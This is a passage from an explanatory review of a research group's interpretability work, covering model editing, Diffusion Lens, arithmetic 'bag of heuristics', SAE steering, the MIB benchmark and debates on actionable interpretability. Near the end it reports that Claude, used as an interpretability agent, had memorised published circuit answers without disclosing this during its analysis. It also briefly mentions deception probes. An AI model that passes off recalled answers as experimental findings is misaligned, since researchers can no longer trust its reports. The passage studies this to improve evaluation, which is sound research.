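| Fine-tuning layer 35 | 100.0 | 46.1 | 5.6 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 71.9 | 10.9 |
| Adding the word's vector in layer 35 | 99.4 | 41.6 | 6.0 |

These percentages are lower than those of Meng and colleagues because the answer must be the most probable of all words, not just more probable than one alternative. The shortcut is clearly worse than ROME on paraphrases and related prompts, but it comes close to fine-tuning the same layer in all three columns. This supports the explanation, since the shortcut was meant to imitate fine-tuning. Katz and colleagues present it as a case study and do not recommend it for practical use. They studied single updates on short prompts, whereas real training combines many examples over many steps, usually with an optimiser that rescales the gradients.

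*REVS* (2024), part of Tomer Ashuach's work on making models forget, edits the neurons that promote particular words. This lowers the rank of memorised private data in the model's vocabulary projections. The method outperformed six others at removing such data and resisting attempts to extract it.

### Pictures from the middle of a text encoder

In image generators such as Stable Diffusion, a text encoder (a language model) converts the prompt into activations, and a diffusion model uses them to turn random noise into a picture. In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) gave the diffusion model activations from earlier layers of the encoder instead of the last one, after applying the encoder's usual final rescaling. The pictures show how much of the prompt the diffusion model can recover from each layer, and the method requires no training.

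They examined Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Deep Floyd, another image generator, generating pictures from every fourth layer. Human annotators and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, answered about 66,560 questions about the pictures, such as whether an object had the right colour. In Deep Floyd, single objects usually emerged between layers 4 and 16, objects with a specified colour between layers 16 and 20, and pairs of coloured objects between layers 20 and 24. For the prompt "A cake on a cloud", layer 8 produced a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 produced a cake with clouds as frosting, and only the final layer produced a cake on a cloud.

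Which of two things in a prompt appeared first depended on the encoder. In Deep Floyd's encoder, T5, the noun higher in the sentence's grammatical structure appeared first in about 51% of prompts, whether or not it came first in the sentence. In Stable Diffusion's encoder, CLIP, the sentence's first noun appeared first in 55% to 58% of prompts, whatever its grammatical role. This might be because T5 was trained on text alone, while CLIP was trained to match captions with images. But the encoders differ in other ways too, and the comparison used only 40 prompts for each word order.

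Familiar animals such as the kangaroo emerged as early as layer 8, but rare ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, emerged mostly in the top layers. In T5, a rare animal often appeared first as a generic animal, then as a mammal or bird, and finally as the right species. Toker and colleagues contrast this gradual retrieval with the view of Meng and colleagues that facts are localized in specific layers. The evidence for gradual retrieval is indirect, because the diffusion model learned to read only the encoder's last layer. An early layer could contain the right species in a form that the diffusion model can't use. The experiments also didn't test whether changing one layer would change the animal.

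The method is more convincing as a way to diagnose errors. In about 80% of the failures on simple prompts with a coloured object or a spatial relation, at least one earlier layer gave a correct picture. With "A green cat and a blue rocket", the encoder produced each object correctly in separate pictures but failed to combine them. With "A black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer, perhaps because "black bear" is a common phrase. Most of the prompts were short and automatically generated. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) extends the idea to models that take images as input, and visualises the contributions of individual parts of a layer.

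### How a language model subtracts

Yaniv Nikankin studied whether language models learn a general procedure for arithmetic, like the column subtraction taught in school, or memorise answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested four models: GPT-J, Pythia (6.9 billion parameters) and two sizes of Llama 3 (8 billion and 70 billion). The prompts were bare calculations such as "226 − 68 =", and they kept only those that the model answered correctly.

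They first used activation patching to find the circuit, the subset of components that does the task. In the smaller Llama, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. They measured the circuit's faithfulness by replacing all activations outside it with averages. The circuit retained 96% of the model's performance, and the MLPs at the last position needed about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%.

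Most of these neurons follow narrow numerical rules. One neuron, for example, is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. To see how such rules can combine, add two invented neurons. One is active when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 8, and raises the scores of numbers ending in 8. The other is active for results between 140 and 160, and raises those numbers. If each neuron adds one point, the candidates for 226 − 68 score as follows:

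| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | 140 to 160 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The model outputs the correct answer, 158, although no single neuron identifies it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule.

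To test whether the rules matter, they switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on sums that fit that type's rule, and by less on other sums. In a second experiment, they worked out which rules applied to a given sum and switched off neurons for those rules. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for other rules. In Pythia, switching off 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even early in training.

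The ablations show that these neurons cause the right answers, and that their rules predict which problems the model will do worse on when the neurons are ablated. The further claim that the models use no algorithm depends partly on what counts as an algorithm. Rules for the approximate size of a result and for its last digit would together amount to a method of subtraction if they were reliable enough. In Llama they are not fully reliable. More neurons had rules that applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but in total these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support.

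The study covers only numbers that the model reads as a single token, up to 1,000 in Llama 3. The paper notes that models that read each digit separately may work differently. Models that write out their working may also differ. The researchers also defined the types of rules themselves, by looking at the neurons' activity.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) extended the group's earlier work on circuits in *Same Task, Different Circuits*. They gave three models the same tasks, such as counting objects, as text and as images, and found that the circuits for text and images shared only 18% of their components on average. Feeding the image's activations from later layers back into earlier ones raised accuracy on images by 4.6 points, closing about a third of the gap to text.

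*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, with Bau, 2025) addresses a flaw in automatic searches for circuits. These searches often add up a connection's effects over all word positions, so positive and negative effects cancel out. In a test on GPT-2 small, scoring each position separately produced much smaller circuits with similar faithfulness. The method also groups words by their role so that it works on sentences of different lengths.

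### Choosing features that change the output

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor tool for controlling a model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept, and researchers can steer the model's text towards a concept by strengthening its feature. They usually choose features by looking at the text that activates them.

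Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that this often selects the wrong ones. They use vocabulary projection to find the 20 words most associated with each feature, and calculate two scores. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature which are among those 20. For the output score, they strengthen the feature while the model reads the neutral words "In my experience," and check whether it becomes more likely to say one of the 20 next. If $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked of these words, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, the output score is the increase in

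$$\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

For a word near the top of the ranking, this is almost the same as its probability.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with two and nine billion parameters. Features with high input scores were mostly in the early layers, and those with high output scores were mostly in the late ones. Few features scored high on both. For example, one feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of practically zero. Strengthening it did nothing at first, and then made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and it led the model to write about a girl with messy hair.

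Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the number of concept words in a short generated text from about 0.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the score and the test use the same 20 words. A better test is AxBench, a benchmark on which another group had found SAEs poor at steering. AxBench combines ratings of whether the text includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The results below are for the larger Gemma, and higher scores are better. LoRA, one of the comparison methods, trains a small set of additional weights on examples of the concept.

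| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published figures. When the researchers repeated AxBench's experiment without filtering, they got higher scores than the published ones, and filtering raised those scores by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. They suggest their unfiltered scores were higher because they sampled different instructions or because the language model that rates the texts is inconsistent. AxBench also pairs each concept with a particular feature, so discarding a feature seems to remove its concept from the average, while the other methods had to handle every concept.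 The filter does identify features that steer better, but it contributes less than the reported improvement, and simply asking the model works about twice as well.

Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma 2 and strengthened one feature at a time. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) supports their criticism of choosing features by activation. It reports that, across several methods and tasks, the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are often not the best for steering. It also proposes including similar features that the usual rankings miss, because an SAE can split one concept among several features.

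## How far have the group's methods and criticisms spread?

BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on interpreting neural networks that process language, began in 2018 and meets alongside one of the field's large conferences. Belinkov co-edited its proceedings in 2019 and 2020. For the ninth edition, in Budapest in October 2026, BlackboxNLP (2026) lists eight organisers, including Belinkov and three current or former members of his group: Mueller, Arad and Tutek. The workshop is small. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* lists 28 full papers for 2025.

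The Association for Computational Linguistics circulated a call for papers announcing a special track on reproducibility and reliability at the ninth BlackboxNLP workshop (ACL, 2026). The organizers invited researchers to retest published results with stronger baselines, other models or other measures, and welcomed negative results (BlackboxNLP, 2026). They also warned that probes, SAEs and causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Belinkov's 2021 review had recommended such networks as a baseline for probes, so one of its criticisms is now on the workshop's agenda. This is weak evidence that others agree, however, because Belinkov helps set that agenda.

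### A common vocabulary

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, tried to give the field a shared framework. Bau and Belinkov were the last two authors. The survey describes an interpretability method as a choice of mediator, the internal component through which an input affects the output, together with a way of searching for the mediators that matter. In the studies with Shieber, the mediators were neurons and attention heads. Whole layers are quicker to test because there are few of them, but each one does many things at once. Neurons are more precise but often hard to interpret. A more flexible choice is a direction, which is a weighted sum of neurons:

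$$d=\alpha a_i+\beta a_j+\dots+b$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of two neurons. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. There are infinitely many directions, so researchers can't test each one and have to train something to find the weights. Probes and SAEs both do this, probes with labelled examples and SAEs without them. The older criticism of probes therefore also applies to SAEs, since finding a direction with either method doesn't establish that the model uses it.

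The survey says that the 2020 paper by Vig and colleagues popularised causal interpretability, but Belinkov co-wrote both the survey and that paper. The survey also mentions earlier interventions, including work by Bau and others in 2019 that switched neurons on and off in image generators. Also in 2020, Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts published the same kind of intervention as Vig and colleagues in the BlackboxNLP proceedings, which Belinkov co-edited. Later papers from Belinkov's group credit both teams with activation patching.

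### A benchmark for interpretability methods

The survey called for standard evaluations, and some of its authors then built one, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). Seven of the paper's 23 authors were at the Technion and four at Northeastern, including Bau. The paper credits Belinkov with conceiving the benchmark.

MIB has four tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), a model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The others are two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours stated in the prompt, and school science questions. MIB uses five models. Four are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, which range from 117 million to eight billion parameters. The fifth is a network that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit.

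One track compares methods for finding circuits. It defines the faithfulness of a circuit $\mathcal{C}$ as

$$f=\frac{m(\mathcal{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N})-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer, $\mathcal{N}$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component disabled. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers had used faithfulness for two different purposes, so they calculate two scores over a range of circuit sizes. One is the average of $f$, which rewards finding components that help with the task. The other is the average distance between $f$ and 1, which rewards behaving like the full model. Suppose a method's circuits had $f=1.4$ at every size. The first score would be an excellent 1.4, but the second would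 be a mediocre 0.4, because the circuits do the task better than the model they are supposed to explain.

The best method overall was a version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). Ordinary activation patching needs a separate run for every connection, which takes too long in large models, whereas EAP-IG estimates all the effects together. For each component, it multiplies the difference between the activations on two inputs by the gradient (how fast the output changes with the activation), averaged over several points between those inputs. On indirect object identification (IOI) in Llama, the circuits it found had an average distance of 0.01 from the full model's behaviour, compared with 0.74 for random circuits.

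EAP-IG sometimes did much better than the exact calculation it approximates. On IOI in Qwen, EAP-IG had a distance of 0.02, compared with 0.49 for the exact calculation. Mueller and colleagues suggest the exact method did worse because it is so slow that they ran it on too few examples. They also note that measuring each connection alone may not predict what happens when many change together, which is the problem Vig and colleagues had found with neurons. Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Belinkov published EAP-IG in 2024, and Hanna and Belinkov also worked on the benchmark, so entries from other researchers matter for the ranking's credibility.

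The other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular concept. For example, in 17 + 25 the last digits add up to 12, so a one carries over, while in 30 + 47 nothing carries. If a researcher has found the features that store the carried one, replacing their values during the first sum with those from the second should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The table shows the percentage of such interventions that had the expected result in Llama, averaged over layers. The city questions come from an additional dataset, RAVEL.

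| What the researchers changed | Continent of a city | Answer to a colour question | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by DAS | 75 | 94 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 68 | 86 | 47 |
| Selected SAE features | 64 | 80 | 38 |
| All activations at that position | 53 | 77 | 35 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) unsurprisingly did best, since it was the only method that learned its directions from examples of the concept. The more informative result is that SAE features worked no better than the model's own neurons, despite requiring extra training. But the test covers only concepts the researchers had specified in advance, and SAEs may be more useful for discovering concepts nobody has thought to look for.

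All the methods did badly at finding the variable for the carried 1, and in Gemma they performed at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form these methods can't detect. The first explanation would fit the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin found in Llama 3.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition using MIB, in which four teams entered ten methods. Three teams worked on circuits, including one from Belinkov's own group. That team discarded connections whose effects changed sign when it resampled the data, and its circuits often came very close to the full model's behaviour. On colour questions in Llama, however, its circuits were further from that behaviour than those of standard EAP-IG, with a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.14. A team that combined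 several existing methods was better at finding helpful components. Arad and colleagues declare no overall winner.

One team entered the other track. It added non-linear functions to DAS, which raised the average score for a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible functions might find almost any concept, even one that the model doesn't contain, and compare this to probes that memorise their training data. Only three outside teams entered the competition, so it is modest evidence that other researchers have adopted the benchmark.

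### Should interpretability have to be useful?

Belinkov (2025), in the talk *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, acknowledged that interpretability had not solved many problems that users of language models run into, such as silly counting mistakes. He argued that interpretability is useful for scientific insight, efficient repairs and monitoring new capabilities. His examples of repairs were removing personal information from a model's weights and training a model not to activate features linked to making a virus. But he said most research had dealt with simple tasks in small models and required a lot of work. He called for automation, better algorithms and better evaluation.

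*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for this kind of usefulness. Haklay and Reusch are co-authors, but Belinkov is not. The paper calls interpretability research actionable if its findings inform decisions outside interpretability that people would not otherwise have made. It assesses this on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action, and validation is how much evidence there is that the action works. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" is low on both, while the paper rates model editing with ROME high on both.

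Researchers who follow their checklist define a goal, identify an audience, propose actions, test them, use realistic settings, and judge success by practical measures, such as whether a method beats prompting or fine-tuning. Some of the group's own work would fail this last test, including Arad's SAE steering, which did worse than prompting.

Orgad and colleagues report, as evidence of a problem, that at least one reviewer flagged 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability as insufficiently actionable. The figure is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because researchers had chosen to submit to a workshop on that subject and one reviewer's objection was enough for a paper to be counted. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) drew on broader evidence, citations among more than 185,000 papers and a survey of 138 researchers,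 and found that other language researchers often cite interpretability work and build on it. Orgad and colleagues, who include Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva, stress in their position paper that this influence is mostly conceptual and that few citations credit interpretability work with changing how people train, design or evaluate models.

Bau has defended curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues say they don't disagree, since they want the field to keep track of usefulness without demanding it of every paper.

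Jessica Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, objects that calls for concrete tasks don't define what a task is. In Hullman's example, auditors use sparse autoencoder explanations to judge whether a model's training data included toxic comments. To make sense of the results, researchers must specify the possible facts (toxic data or not), the possible actions (flag the model or not), what information the auditors see, how it relates statistically to the facts, and how to score the auditors' decisions. They can then calculate how well an ideal reasoner would do with and without that information.

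If half of the models had toxic training data, guessing would be right 50% of the time. If an ideal reasoner could reach only 55% with everything the auditors see, no explanation could raise accuracy more than five points above guessing, and a disappointing result would reflect the limits of the task more than those of SAEs. Hullman notes that explanations calculated from the model can't raise this 55% limit, but they can help real auditors get closer to it.

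This objection is strongest for studies in which people read explanations and then make a decision. It matters less for model editing, where researchers can measure the edited model's answers and compare them with the results of fine-tuning. The checklist includes a goal, an audience and a baseline, but no way to tell whether a task leaves room for improvement. Hullman's calculation would provide one.

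Google DeepMind and Anthropic also moved towards practical goals in 2025. Neel Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a "pragmatic" approach that concentrates on specific problems and uses proxy tasks to measure progress. Anthropic examined internal activations during a safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepMind's standard, as Hullman quotes it, is whether methods solve problems "on the critical path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Orgad and colleagues use a broader standard that also counts better performance and help for users such as doctors.

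The group has personal links to both companies. Nanda discussed MIB with its authors early on, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic co-wrote the survey on mediators. Neither link shows that the group caused the companies' change of direction. Orgad and colleagues cite DeepMind's proposal among the calls for demonstrable results, so on this point the documented influence runs from DeepMind to them.

### Agents that explain circuits

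In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), with Belinkov as last author, used Claude Opus 4.1 to build an agent that automates interpretability by planning and running experiments. They took circuits for six tasks from published studies and asked the agent to work out what each component does. The agent could patch activations, inspect attention and write new prompts, then revise its hypothesis based on the results. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component analysis. GPT-5 then matched its explanations to the published ones.

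The agent often agreed with the human researchers, but it did not consistently outperform a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and interpreted them in one go. The published answers used for comparison were also less reliable than assumed. One study had labelled an attention head in the model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token got the most attention only 42% of the time.

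A more serious problem was that Claude had memorized some of the answers. When the researchers asked about the IOI circuit without providing any experimental results, Claude listed the heads and their functions. It had never mentioned this knowledge during the analysis. To test whether Claude was just reciting from memory, the researchers mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy fell substantially when the shuffled share exceeded 70%, so Claude must have relied on the experiments to some extent. Smaller amounts of noise made little difference, either because Claude had memorized the answers or because it could still detect the pattern.

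An agent can score well by memorising papers, just as a probe can by memorising words. Scrambling the agent's evidence controls for this, much as Hewitt and Liang's random labels did for probes.

They also propose a test that needs no published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good explanation should group interchangeable heads together. The human researchers' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and random ones scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The test separates the human groupings from random ones, but the low human scores suggest that either the groupings or the test is imperfect. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept.

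### What do outsiders take from the group?

The group's work has led at least one outside team to design a benchmark differently. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), at George Mason and Ohio State universities, developed a similar agent at about the same time. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, they left two IOI tasks out of their benchmark of 84 small circuits because an agent might have memorised the answers, citing Haklay and colleagues. Their best agent described the overall task correctly for 83% of the circuits.

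*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses one of the group's methods, EAP-IG, along with MIB's colour questions, to extract circuits for six tasks from five models. Different examples of the same task mostly used the same attention heads and MLPs, but removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their task, but the neurons varied greatly from one example to the next. A circuit can therefore be important for a task and still reveal little about how the model does that specific task.

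In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) extend the group's criticism of probes to causal methods, the group's preferred remedy. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. They cite Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy for the point that probes detect what a network encodes, not what it uses. They also doubt causal methods, including those of Vig and of Meng, because removing a component may have no effect if another takes over its function, and because researchers may find several incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. They recommend comparing every finding with results from networks that can't contain the mechanism, such as ones with random weights. BlackboxNLP's 2026 challenge cites their paper.

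Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, credit the warning about probes to Hewitt and Liang and to Elazar and colleagues, as well as to Belinkov. They used an SAE to break down a probe that detects whether Gemma 2 will answer "true" or "false". Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed 13% of the answers, while removing 16 that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%. This supports Belinkov's distinction between encoded and used information, though only for one probe and one model.

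Some of the evidence for the group's influence is weaker. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) cites Ravichander's paper and Orgad's on hallucinations, but a citation alone shows only that the authors knew of the work. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) found that deception probes often react to harmless sarcasm or recitation. It also warns that probes and SAEs may pick up statistical regularities that the model doesn't use, but for this it cites Lee Sharkey and colleagues, and Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq, rather than Belinkov.
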